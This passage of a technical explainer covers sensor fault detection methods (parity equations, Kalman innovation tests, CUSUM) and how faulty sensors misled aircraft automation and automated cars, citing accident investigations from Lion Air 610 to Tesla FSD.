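| Wheel speed 0.5 m/s too high | +0.5 | +0.5 for one second, then 0 | 0 |
| Satellite speed 0.5 m/s too high | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 for one second, then 0 |
| Acceleration 0.5 m/s² too high | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wheel speed stuck while the car gains 2 m/s per second | −2 after one second, −4 after two | −2 | 0 |
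| Wheel speed drifting up by 0.01 m/s per second | grows by 0.01 per second | +0.01 | 0 |

A constant bias is easy to detect but hard to isolate. After one second only r₁ remains, and its value of +0.5 could mean either that the wheel speed is too high or that the satellite speed is too low. To tell which, the monitor has to store the pattern from the moment of onset. For the drift, r₂ is so small that it is lost in the noise. Comparing speeds 100 seconds apart would raise r₂ to 1 m/s, but an accelerometer bias of only 0.01 m/s² would then add an error of the same size.

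*Reliable dual-redundant sensor failure detection and identification for the NASA F-8 DFBW aircraft* (Deckert, Desai and colleagues, 1978) uses the motion equations that connect different instruments to identify which of two duplicate sensors has failed. The method was developed for the F-8, an experimental jet with computerised controls, and worked on simulated faults and on faults added to recorded flight data. It also suits a system where voting has left only two sensors of one type.

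Analytical redundancy makes certification harder. Hu and Seiler point out that engineers can calculate the reliability of duplicate sensors from the known failure rates of the parts, but the reliability of analytical redundancy also depends on how well the detection algorithm works.

### Parity equations and imperfect models

Chow, Lou and colleagues (1984), in *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection*, give a general recipe for such residuals. They describe the machine by

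x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) and y(k) = C·x(k),

where x is the state, u the command and y the list of readings. After subtracting the effect of the commands from the readings, they form a weighted sum of the latest p + 1 sets of readings:

r(k) = g₀·y(k−p) + … + g_p·y(k).

If the weights satisfy g₀C + g₁CA + … + g_pCAᵖ = 0, the unknown state cancels, leaving a parity equation in which r(k) is zero as long as every sensor works. The residual r₂ is an example with p = 1, weights of −1 and +1, and the measured acceleration used as the command. Rearranging a parity equation gives what Chow and colleagues call a synthetic measurement, a value computed from other data that a monitor can compare directly with one sensor's reading.

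Real models are never exact, and their errors can look like sensor faults. On a 5% uphill slope, gravity adds about 0.49 m/s² to the accelerometer's reading, which produces almost the same pattern as the accelerometer bias in the table. To limit the effect of such errors, Chow and colleagues list several plausible versions of the model and look for weights that keep r small under all of them. A singular value decomposition ranks the possible parity equations from most to least robust.

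In the car, r₁ would rank highest because a slope does not affect it. But r₁ cannot be used to detect a faulty accelerometer. Chow and colleagues therefore offer a second version of the calculation to find residuals that stay small in normal operation and become large under one particular fault.

### Testing the innovations of a Kalman filter

A Kalman filter predicts the next reading from a linear model, then corrects its estimate of the state by a fraction of the residual, called the innovation ν. It also calculates the variance V that ν should have. *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems* (Willsky, 1984) describes ν²/V as the critical quantity for judging how well a filter tracks the data. For several sensors, this becomes νᵀV⁻¹ν, which follows a chi-squared distribution if the model is right and the noise is Gaussian.

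Suppose the filter predicts 10.0 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, and the sensor reads 10.6 m/s. Then ν²/V = 0.36/0.04 = 9, so the reading is three standard deviations from the prediction. A working sensor deviates at least this much in about 1 of 370 readings, or about once every 37 seconds at ten readings a second. If the model is correct, innovations are uncorrelated over time, so a long run with the same sign suggests a fault even when each value is small.

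### A bank of filters

To identify the fault as well, a monitor can run several filters side by side, each built on a different hypothesis, such as "no fault" or "wheel speed 0.2 m/s too high". In the method Willsky describes, each new reading updates the probability pᵢ of hypothesis i by Bayes' rule:

new pᵢ = pᵢ·Lᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼLⱼ,

where Lᵢ is the probability density that filter i gave to the reading. If the bias equals one standard deviation of the noise, a reading exactly that much too high multiplies the odds of a fault by e^0.5 ≈ 1.65. Starting from a probability of 0.001, 14 such readings raise it above one half.

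During a long healthy period, the probability of a fault keeps shrinking until the computer rounds it to zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise it again. Willsky prevents this by setting a lower limit on the probability, between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵. In the example, a limit of 10⁻⁵ would increase the detection time from 14 readings to about 24.

The onset time is also unknown, and a strict treatment needs a separate filter for every possible onset of each fault. With three faults and 100 time steps, that makes 301 filters, including one for normal operation. The generalized likelihood ratio method avoids this by running only the filter for normal operation and checking whether its innovations match the pattern that each fault would produce.

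In another design, each filter, or observer, leaves out a different sensor and uses all the others. If the wheel sensor fails, every observer that uses it predicts poorly, while the one that leaves it out stays accurate.

### Adding up small residuals with CUSUM

A test of single readings is slow to find small biases. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the evidence:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k).

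Here z is the residual divided by its normal standard deviation, and the monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. The allowance k stops ordinary noise from accumulating. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift one wants to find, because this gives the shortest delay for a given rate of false alarms. For a bias of one standard deviation, k is therefore 0.5. An invented run with h = 5 looks like this:

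| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 | −0.3 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| S | 0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5.6 |

The alarm comes at the tenth reading, although no single residual reaches three standard deviations. This sum detects only positive biases, so a two-sided test runs a second sum with −z in place of z, as *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes.

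The average run length is the number of readings one can expect before an alarm. The statistics software JMP gives these values for k = 0.5 and h = 5, which match the two-sided test:

| Bias, in standard deviations | Three-sigma test of single readings | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |

CUSUM detects a bias of one standard deviation four times as fast and has fewer false alarms. A one-sided test would have half as many false alarms, about one every 930 readings.

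### Why slow drift escapes an adaptive filter

These run lengths apply only if the bias stays in the residual. In a Kalman filter it often shrinks, because the filter corrects its estimate towards the faulty reading. Suppose the true speed is constant and the filter corrects by a fraction L = 0.2 of each innovation. After a sudden bias of one standard deviation, the bias in the residual then shrinks by 20% per reading. Without noise, the CUSUM would peak at about 1, far below the limit of 5, and fall back to zero.

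If a sensor drifts by r per reading, the estimate has to rise by r each time to keep up. It rises by L times the innovation, so the innovation settles at r/L. Suppose the speedometer drifts by 0.01 m/s per second and delivers ten readings a second. Then r is 0.001 m/s, and with L = 0.2 the innovation settles at 0.005 m/s. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, that is a fortieth of a standard deviation. After 100 seconds the speed estimate is wrong by about 1 m/s, and the innovation is still 0.005 m/s.

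The drift can be detected by comparing the faulty sensor with a reference that does not follow it. For example, the difference between wheel and satellite speed keeps growing. If the noise in that difference is also 0.2 m/s, CUSUM detects the drift within about 15 seconds, when the error is about 0.15 m/s.

Recent learned controllers can have the same weakness. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (Nuchkrua and Boonto, 2026) uses a neural network to predict the next observation, then measures the "surprise" of the actual observation o as −log p(o), where p(o) is the probability density the network gave it. For a Gaussian prediction with fixed variance, this equals ν²/(2V) plus a constant, so it is a learned version of the innovation test. When surprise is high, the controller stays farther from its safety limits while the network adapts,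 and a cap limits how fast the network can change.

That suits a lasting change in the environment. But if the network learns to predict a drifting sensor's readings, the surprise disappears and the safety margin shrinks again, even though the estimated state is still wrong. The account of the adaptation is also inconsistent. In the text, the network adapts faster when surprise is high, but the theorem that limits the change assumes a step size whose upper limit falls as surprise rises.

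### Replacing the faulty reading

After isolating a faulty sensor, a monitor can stop using it or replace its reading with an estimate from a virtual sensor, which is a model that estimates one quantity from other sensors. In the car, a virtual sensor could estimate wheel speed from satellite speed and acceleration. Because this estimate is computed from those two sensors, comparing it with them cannot reveal a second fault.

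Virtual sensors also depend on their inputs being reliable. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, tested this on nine datasets, for tasks such as estimating a race car's sideways speed or a battery's charge. They applied ten faults to one input at a time, at severities up to three standard deviations. Every model did worse than a constant guess in at least one setting.

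The table gives averages over the datasets. Each of the two error columns has its own scale, where 1 would mean the lowest error on every dataset. TST is a transformer, a network built on attention.

| Model | Error without faults | Error with faults | Its own error with faults ÷ without |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernTCN, a convolutional network | 1.03 | 1.40 | 2.11 |
| XGBoost, a set of decision trees | 1.45 | 1.20 | 1.28 |
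| TST, standard training | 1.33 | 1.48 | 1.72 |
| TST, adversarial training | 1.76 | 1.43 | 1.25 |
| TST, sensor dropout | 1.69 | 1.62 | 1.48 |
| TST, pretrained on simulated faults | 1.60 | 1.32 | 1.27 |

Adversarial training lowered the error with faults by only 3% and raised the error without faults by 33%, so most of the large apparent gain in the last column comes from that increase. These models only make predictions and do not control anything, but this is a direct test of training inside a small norm ball against realistic sensor faults, and it shows little benefit.

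Brandt and colleagues also assumed a perfect detector and replaced the faulty input with its average. The network trained with sensor dropout then had an error only 3.4% above its own normal level. They conclude that dropout and fault detection work well together, but the network's error after the replacement was still about 31% higher than that of the standard TST with all sensors working. Training with dropout is worthwhile only if faults are common or harmful enough to justify less accurate estimates the rest of the time.

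### Correcting, relearning or falling back

If the fault is a steady bias, the monitor can estimate it and subtract it. Averaging 100 independent residuals with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s gives the bias to within about 0.02 m/s. Subtracting it correctly requires knowing which sensor is biased. If the satellite speed is biased, adjusting the wheel speed to match it adds the bias to an accurate reading.

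An agent can also relearn its task with the broken sensor. In *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Schoepp, Taghian and colleagues (2024) froze the reading from one joint's position sensor on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. They compared this with a slipping elbow joint, a mechanical fault that leaves the readings accurate.

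| PPO agent | Frozen sensor | Slipping joint |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy, before any relearning | −47.7 | −2.0 |
| Old policy after 30,000 more steps | −47.5 | between −1.0 and −1.7 |
| New policy after 30,000 steps | about −24 | between −1.0 and −1.7 |

With the frozen sensor, the old policy was a worse starting point for relearning than random weights. PPO changes a policy only gradually, and this one relied on a reading that no longer carried any information. Even after 50,000 steps, or 0.6 hours of robot time, the new policy reached only −20. The abstract's claim that both tested algorithms recover near-normal performance does not hold for this fault. Relearning also needs a correct reward, which a robot with a faulty position sensor may be unable to measure.

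Few machines can train for half an hour after a fault. A simpler controller that does not use the suspect sensor can take over at once and bring the machine to a safe stop, usually while running it at lower speed. AGARD's lectures cover such reversion modes and the jolts that switching can cause. To prevent repeated switching, the monitor should require a long period of normal residuals before it restores the sensor.

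### The danger of removing a healthy sensor

Every response does harm if the alarm is false. Suppose the wheel speed is 0.5 m/s too high and the car averages it with a correct satellite speed, so the average is 0.25 m/s too high. Removing the wheel sensor eliminates the error, but removing the satellite sensor by mistake doubles it to 0.5 m/s.

Raising the limit h makes false alarms much rarer and delays detection only modestly. The first row below uses JMP's figures, and the others come from a standard approximation for the two-sided test with k = 0.5 and ten readings a second.

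| Limit h | Average time between false alarms | Delay for a bias of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47 seconds | 1 second |
| 10 | 2 hours | 2 seconds |
| 15 | 12 days | 3 seconds |
| 20 | 5 years | 4 seconds |

If the sensor fails once in 10,000 hours, a limit of 10 produces about 5,000 false alarms for every true one, while a limit of 20 produces about one false alarm for every four true ones.

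These intervals account only for independent Gaussian noise, and in practice errors in the model may cause most false alarms. If the noise in r₂ is 0.2 m/s, the 5% slope shifts r₂ by more than two standard deviations, which would trigger even the highest limit within about two seconds. *Development of an adaptive failure detection and identification system for detecting aircraft control element failures* (Bundick, 1990) reports that in simulations of a Boeing 737, a detector for faulty control elements performed well in calm air but had an unacceptable number of false alarms in turbulence. A builder should therefore measure false alarms on slopes, in wind and on slippery roads before letting a monitor remove anything.

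### When the controller is a neural network

For the simple controller at the start, a sensor bias of b moves the machine to −b, so the harm is easy to calculate. A neural network's response to the same bias has no such formula, so a builder has to measure it by fault injection. The builder also has to test the response to an alarm, because removing a sensor may do more harm than the fault unless training included missing sensors. If the policy has a memory, it still contains the faulty readings from before the alarm. The agent then has to return to a saved earlier state and recompute from there, as DA-Dreamer does when a late reading arrives.

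When a network also makes the predictions, the residuals may be correlated and far from Gaussian. Willsky found that a bank of filters still works well with non-Gaussian noise. But published run lengths no longer apply, so the builder has to set the limit from long fault-free recordings.

A detector can complement an observation certificate by quickly catching errors larger than ε. Take the earlier speed policy, with its certified radius of 0.5 m/s, and add a CUSUM test on the difference between wheel and satellite speed, with noise of 0.2 m/s and h = 5. Ignoring the noise itself:

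| Wheel-speed fault | Error leaves the ball | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Drift of 0.01 m/s per second | after 50 seconds | after about 15 seconds |
| Stuck while the car gains 2 m/s per second | by the reading at 0.3 seconds | at 0.4 seconds |

The drifting sensor's error stays within the certified radius until well after the alarm. With the stuck sensor, the policy acts on at least one reading outside that radius before the detector raises an alarm. Raising the alarm threshold h to 20 to avoid false alarms delays the stuck-sensor alarm to 0.7 seconds, when the error is 1.4 m/s. The builder then has to certify a larger radius for this reading or show in closed-loop tests that a few tenths of a second of wrong actions do no harm.

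## How faulty sensors misled automated flight control

A detector helps only if its alarm changes what the controller does with the faulty reading. Aircraft accidents show in detail what happens when it doesn't, because flight recorders store both the sensor readings and the commands that followed. The six flights below all used hand-written control software rather than learned policies.

| Flight | Date | Sensor fault | Did the automation accept the data? | Deaths |
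|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | 7 October 2008 | spikes from one of three data units | yes | 0 |
| XL Airways 888T | 27 November 2008 | two of three angle-of-attack sensors frozen | yes | 7 |
| Turkish Airlines 1951 | 25 February 2009 | false height from one of two altimeters | yes | 9 |
| Air France 447 | 1 June 2009 | ice in the speed probes | no | 228 |
| Lion Air 610 | 29 October 2018 | one angle-of-attack sensor 21° too high | yes | 189 |
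| Ethiopian 302 | 10 March 2019 | one angle-of-attack reading up to 59° too high | mostly | 157 |

The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses much of its lift.

### One wrong angle and repeated nose-down commands

Boeing added a system called MCAS to the 737 MAX to improve the plane's handling at high angles of attack. MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, when the measured angle was high and the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. Indonesian investigators concluded that MCAS relied too heavily on a single angle-of-attack sensor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

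The sensor fault on Lion Air 610 came from a repair. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, explains that the original left sensor had an intermittent break in its wiring. The aircraft's computers detected invalid data and showed warning flags in place of the captain's speed and height. An engineer then fitted a replacement sensor that read 21° too high. Unlike the wiring fault, this error produced readings that looked like valid data, and the installation test did not reveal it.

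On the next flight, MCAS lowered the nose repeatedly until the crew switched off the stabilizer's electric motor. After landing, they reported that the speed and height displays disagreed. They did not mention switching off the motor, or the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The aircraft took off again the following morning.

The flight recorder already showed the 21° difference between the two sensors at 80 knots on the runway, 17 seconds before the first officer called for the nose to lift. Comparing the two readings would have caught the fault before takeoff, but a range check would have missed it because the left sensor's readings, such as 18°, were possible angles.

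The alert for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors was not available on this aircraft. Instead, the crew felt the control column vibrate and saw messages that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, because the computers use the angle of attack to correct both readings. They therefore looked for the unreliable-airspeed checklist, which took the first officer more than a minute to find.

After the flaps retracted for the last time, MCAS activated about 25 times in six and a half minutes. The captain trimmed the nose back up after nearly every activation, then handed control to the first officer. Over the next 45 seconds, MCAS trimmed the nose down for a total of 23 seconds, while the first officer trimmed it up for about 8. The stabilizer moved from 5.4 units to 0.3, close to its nose-down limit of 0, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

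On Ethiopian 302, the left angle-of-attack sensor gave an impossible reading. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) reports that shortly after lift-off its value rose from 35.7° to 74.5° in three-quarters of a second, while the right sensor showed no more than 15.3°. A limit on the value or on its rate of change would have caught this fault even without the second sensor. The Ethiopian investigators attributed the fault to an electrical problem, but the US NTSB found that the sensor's vane broke off after hitting something, most likely a bird, and says the evidence does not support the Ethiopian finding, according to Flightradar24.

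The false angle affected several systems. The left-hand computers used it to calculate a minimum safe speed that was higher than the aircraft's actual speed, so the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate. Later, the flight management computer detected a large difference between the left and right speeds and stopped sending commands to the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, without an explicit alert. The engines stayed near takeoff thrust, and the aircraft exceeded its speed limit of 340 knots. MCAS continued to use the false angle even though the flight management computer had rejected the data.

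The crew switched off the stabilizer's motor after the second MCAS activation, so the third had no effect. They could not move the stabilizer by hand and appear to have switched the motor back on. MCAS activated again five seconds after their last trim input, and the aircraft crashed within half a minute.

### A false height that cut the thrust

A radio altimeter measures height above the ground by timing radio waves. Turkish Airlines 1951 was approaching Amsterdam at about 1,950 feet. Its left altimeter showed −8 feet, and the autothrottle reduced thrust as if the aircraft were about to touch down, according to the Dutch Safety Board (2010). The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives notes that the mode responsible, "retard flare", normally activates only below 27 feet. The mode's other activation conditions, such as the flap setting, were already met.

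Meanwhile, the autopilot kept the aircraft on the glide path to the runway by raising the nose as the speed fell, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. This hid the loss of thrust for a while, because the aircraft stayed where the crew expected it to be.

The crew had little warning. In a human factors study of the accident, Dekker (2023) found no failure flag or warning light for the altimeter, and no display that distinguished retard flare from other modes. The crew had noticed a problem with the left altimeter during the descent, but their manuals had no procedure for it, and their training had not explained that the autothrottle used that altimeter. The timeline in AeroSafety World (2010) shows the speed dropping below the intended approach speed of 144 knots at 750 feet. The stall warning came 24 seconds later, at 460 feet.

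A range check would have missed this fault, since −8 feet is close to what an altimeter should read on the runway. Comparing the two radio altimeters would have revealed a disagreement, and checking both against the pressure altimeters could then have identified the faulty one. There was plenty of time for this, since the left altimeter had been giving wrong readings from about 400 feet in the climb out of Istanbul, according to SKYbrary's *B738, vicinity Amsterdam Netherlands, 2009*.

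### Median voting and a filter that let spikes through

With three sensors, a computer can take the median reading, which a single faulty sensor cannot push outside the range of the other two. If the sensors read 3°, 4° and 60°, the computer uses 4° without having to identify the faulty sensor.

The Airbus A330 flying as Qantas 72 had three units supplying air data. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes how one unit began to output spikes in all its values while the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to spikes in the angle of attack by pitching the aircraft down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling, FlightGlobal reports. A milder pitch-down command followed nearly three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were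 injured.

The other two units worked correctly throughout, as an interim ATSB report notes. The software's spike filter could not handle several spikes from one unit that were 1.2 seconds apart, according to the ATSB findings quoted in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*.

A simplified, invented filter shows how the spacing can matter. It averages two sensors, and when one of them jumps, it holds the last good average for 1.2 seconds and then accepts the current readings without a check. Suppose the true angle is 2° and one sensor jumps to 50°. The output stays at 2° during the hold. If a second spike to 50° arrives just as the hold ends, the output becomes

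(50 + 2)/2 = 26°.

The median of the three sensor readings (2°, 2° and 50°) would have stayed at 2°, so a vote that used all three current readings at every step would have stopped the spikes.

### Two frozen sensors against one

Voting among sensors fails when the same cause affects most of them. XL Airways 888T was a flight to check an Airbus A320's systems before the aircraft went back to its owner. AIN's *A320 accident crew did not notice jammed AOA probes* (2010) reports that maintenance technicians had rinsed the aircraft without properly protecting the angle-of-attack sensors, and water got into two of them. The water froze at altitude. BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, reports that both sensors stopped moving during level flight at about 32,000 feet.

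The frozen readings were probably almost right at first, because the angle of attack hardly changes in steady flight. The crew then slowed the aircraft at low altitude to check its protection against stalling. With invented numbers, and both sensors frozen at 4°, the vote looks like this:

| True angle | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4° | 4° | 4° | 4° | 4° |
| 8° | 4° | 4° | 8° | 4° |
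| 12° | 4° | 4° | 12° | 4° |
| 16° | 4° | 4° | 16° | 4° |

The working sensor becomes the outlier, so a system that removes outliers would remove it. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* explains that the protection did not activate on the real flight. The aircraft stalled, and the crew, unaware that the sensors had frozen, lost control.

A test for stuck values could have caught the fault, since neither sensor moved while the aircraft descended, levelled off and slowed down. Estimating the angle of attack from the aircraft's speed and weight could also have caught it, because a slower aircraft needs a larger angle to stay level.

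### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose each of three sensors fails on a given flight with probability p = 0.001. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two fail is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003,

or about 3 in a million. Even some of these cases are harmless, because if one sensor reads too high and another too low, the median is still the good reading.

Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a cause that strikes all three together, such as ice or a washing error. The probability of this event is

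0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. This path alone is about 33 times as likely as an independent double failure.

Adding more sensors of the same kind barely helps. With five sensors, independent faults make the median fail only about once in 100 million flights, because at least three sensors must fail together, but a shared cause still makes it fail once in 10,000 flights. To make shared-cause failures as rare as independent double failures among three sensors, a designer would have to ensure that only about one failure in 330 has a shared cause. Using different types of sensor, placing them in different positions and maintaining them separately all lower that share. For example, barring the same technician from servicing all three sensors on the same day would make one washing error less likely to disable two of them.

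### Handing control to the crew

On Air France 447, the automation rejected the faulty data. As the A330 crossed the Atlantic at night, ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, which measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The flight control system detected inconsistent airspeed readings. It disengaged the autopilot and autothrottle, as designed, and switched to a mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

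All three probes failed from a common cause, as two of the sensors had on XL Airways 888T, but the probes' readings disagreed. A comparison detects the fault when probes ice up at slightly different times and give different speeds. It misses the fault when sensors freeze at almost the same angle, because their readings agree.

The crew saw the speed on the left display fall from about 275 knots to 60. The captain was resting, and the two co-pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude without knowing their speed. *A332, en-route, Atlantic Ocean, 2009* reports that the displayed speeds were wrong for only 29 seconds on the left, 54 on the standby instrument and up to 61 on the right. By then the pilot had raised the nose too far. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) says the BEA lists the inconsistent speeds and the "inappropriate control inputs" among the causes.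 The BEA's director, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, put the most weight on the crew's loss of situation awareness.

The sensor check worked, but the system had no safe response for the minute that followed. The aircraft had been in steady cruise, so keeping roughly the same pitch and thrust would probably have kept it flying until the airspeed readings returned. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter coped with its faulty image timestamps partly because its software could land without the camera, so nobody had to take over.

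The two kinds of failure therefore need different remedies. If the automation accepts a false reading, the designer needs another source of information and a rule for comparing the two. If the automation rejects the reading, the designer has to decide what the aircraft does in the next few seconds and what the crew can see. A pilot who takes over needs to know which data is wrong and which still works, and must have practised the task. Ethiopian 302 had both problems. Its autopilot disengaged and the crew took over, then four seconds later MCAS began to act on the false angle.

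### What designers and regulators changed

Airbus redesigned the A330's algorithm so that wrong data from any one of the three units no longer affects it (ATSB, 2011). The old design had failed in this way only once in more than 28 million flight hours. Replacing the problem probes became mandatory only after the Air France 447 crash. According to the News Tribune, manufacturers had known for years of trouble with certain types.

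As part of the response to the Turkish Airlines 1951 crash, the Dutch Safety Board urged Boeing to stress its advice against using the autopilot and autothrottle for an approach with a faulty radio altimeter, as AVweb's *Faulty Altimeter Downed Boeing 737, Investigators Say* reports. This advice helps only if the crew recognises the fault. The XL Airways report cited the crew's lack of training for check flights, among other factors, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

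The 737 MAX needed the largest changes. KNKT judged both the design and the certification of MCAS inadequate, and noted that the flight manual and crew training had not mentioned it. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lifted its grounding in November 2020, it required software that compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5°. The sensors had differed by 21° and 59° in the two accidents. The new software also stops MCAS from activating repeatedly during a single high-angle event.

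Two sensors are enough for this purpose, although they cannot show which one is wrong, because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. They are not enough to keep the speed and height displays correct or to silence a false stall warning. A US law of 2020 therefore led to further requirements, which are still taking effect. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, gives these dates:

| Date | Change |
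|---|---|
| 20 October 2026 | the FAA certifies the 737 MAX 10, the first airliner to meet all the requirements of the 2020 law, with an enhanced angle-of-attack system |
| October 2027 | newly certificated 737s must have the enhanced angle-of-attack and crew-alerting protections |
| October 2029 | existing 737 MAX aircraft must have them too |

The protections include a system for handling wrong angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings. On both accident flights, the false stall warning had shaken the captain's control column almost until the crash. Boeing plans to make the new system standard across the MAX family, according to ATC News' *U.S. FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, largest member of 737 MAX family* (2026). Boeing had not yet delivered a MAX 10 when the model was certified. The deadlines apply to aircraft registered in the United States, according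 to EconoTimes' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-10, Triggering Safety Upgrade Deadlines* (2026). The last deadline falls 11 years after Lion Air 610.

### Which lessons apply to learned controllers

Some causes of these accidents were specific software rules. MCAS could activate again about five seconds after each correction by the pilot, and nothing limited the total stabilizer movement. The Qantas computers mishandled spikes 1.2 seconds apart, and the Turkish Airlines autothrottle cut the thrust when the height reading was low and a few other conditions were met. A learned policy would not contain these rules, which engineers could find and rewrite, but a similar weakness in a neural network would be harder to find and correct because it would be spread over many weights.

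Ordinary operation is a poor way to find such weaknesses. If the Qantas failure occurs about once in 28 million flight hours, it would take about 84 million hours to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A fault-injection test that varied the gap between two spikes from 0.1 to 3 seconds in 0.1-second steps would need only 30 runs for each flight condition, though the tester would still have to think of injecting pairs of spikes.

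Other causes involved the sensors and what the aircraft used them for, and these apply to any controller. As with the stuck speedometer, a policy with only one angle-of-attack sensor could be certified against a 21° error only if it acted the same way in normal flight and in a deep stall. Such a policy needs a second, independent source of information.

A single faulty sensor can also corrupt several inputs at once. The false angle-of-attack reading on the 737 MAX also changed the left-hand airspeed and altitude readings, so a policy using all three would have received three related errors. A tester who altered only the angle would miss this, as would a designer who treated airspeed and altitude as independent evidence about the angle.

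MCAS was also safer to disable than a learned policy that does all the flying would be. It assisted pilots who could fly without it, so disabling it when its sensors disagreed was safe. Disabling the learned policy would leave the aircraft without a controller unless the designer had provided a fallback.

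## Automated road vehicles in glare, bad weather and unusual scenes

Sensor failures are rare on airliners, but every car sometimes drives into low sun, fog or spray. Automated cars use neural networks to interpret sensor data, so a crash can result from a poor view of the road or from software that misinterprets a clear one. Recent investigations in the United States have found both, as well as cases in which a car recognised a hazard and kept driving.

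### What weather does to cameras, lidar and radar

How weather affects a sensor depends largely on the sensor's wavelength. Fog droplets are about 10 micrometres across, larger than the wavelengths of visible light (about 0.5 micrometres) and lidar (about 1 micrometre), so they scatter both. Automotive radar has a wavelength of nearly 4 mm and passes through fog almost undisturbed. The table gives the main effects, most of which Possenti and colleagues catalogue.

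| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | saturated pixels and stray light | mostly unaffected | unaffected |
| Fog | contrast falls with distance | weak echoes, shorter range | almost unaffected |
| Rain | drops on the lens distort the image | fewer echoes, especially from wet roads | water on the cover weakens the signal |
| Snow | hides lane markings and distant objects | flakes appear as false points | wet snow on the cover weakens the signal |
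| Mud or ice on the sensor | blocks part of the image | blocks some of the beams | weakens the signal |

Glare can erase an object from a camera image. Suppose a road has brightness 0.3 and a dark car on it has brightness 0.2, and stray sunlight adds 0.8 to both. The camera records any value above 1 as 1, so both come out white and no software can find the car in that image. At half the exposure, the values are 0.55 and 0.50, so the car is still faintly visible.

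Fog affects cameras and lidar together. Light from an object crosses the fog once to reach a camera, while a lidar pulse crosses it twice. At the fog density used earlier, 0.02 per metre, an object 100 m away keeps about 14% of its contrast in the camera image, and its lidar echo keeps about 2% of its strength. Spray from a lorry can coat all three kinds of sensor within seconds. A second camera beside the first doesn't help against glare, because both face the same sun.

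Radar has its own weakness. Its waves bounce off walls and barriers, which can create "ghost" objects where the road is empty.

### Three ways to miss an object

A car can miss an object because the sensor did not capture it, as in the overexposed image, or because the software did not recognise what the sensor captured. The car can also fail to detect that its view is degraded, and so neither slow down nor warn anyone.

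The raw recording often shows which failure occurred. If a person can find the object in the recording, the sensor captured it and the recognition software missed it. Otherwise, the car needed another sensor or a lower speed. In either case, an investigator has to check when the system detected that its view was poor.

### Unstable classification in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors worked, and according to the 2019 accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and lidar did so soon afterwards. When radar detected her, the car was travelling at about 44 mph and was some 110 m away from her. A car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 28 m to stop from that speed.

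The software kept switching its classification of the woman between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". With each switch, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path and treated her as a new object, often a stationary one. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. A rule meant to prevent needless braking then delayed the system's response by one second. The safety driver had been looking at a phone.

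A better camera would not have fixed this. The software could have kept a single track of her positions and treated its label for her as uncertain, since steady movement towards the car's lane is dangerous whatever the object is.

### Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras alone, and a human driver must supervise it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the car in the fatal crash hit a pedestrian.

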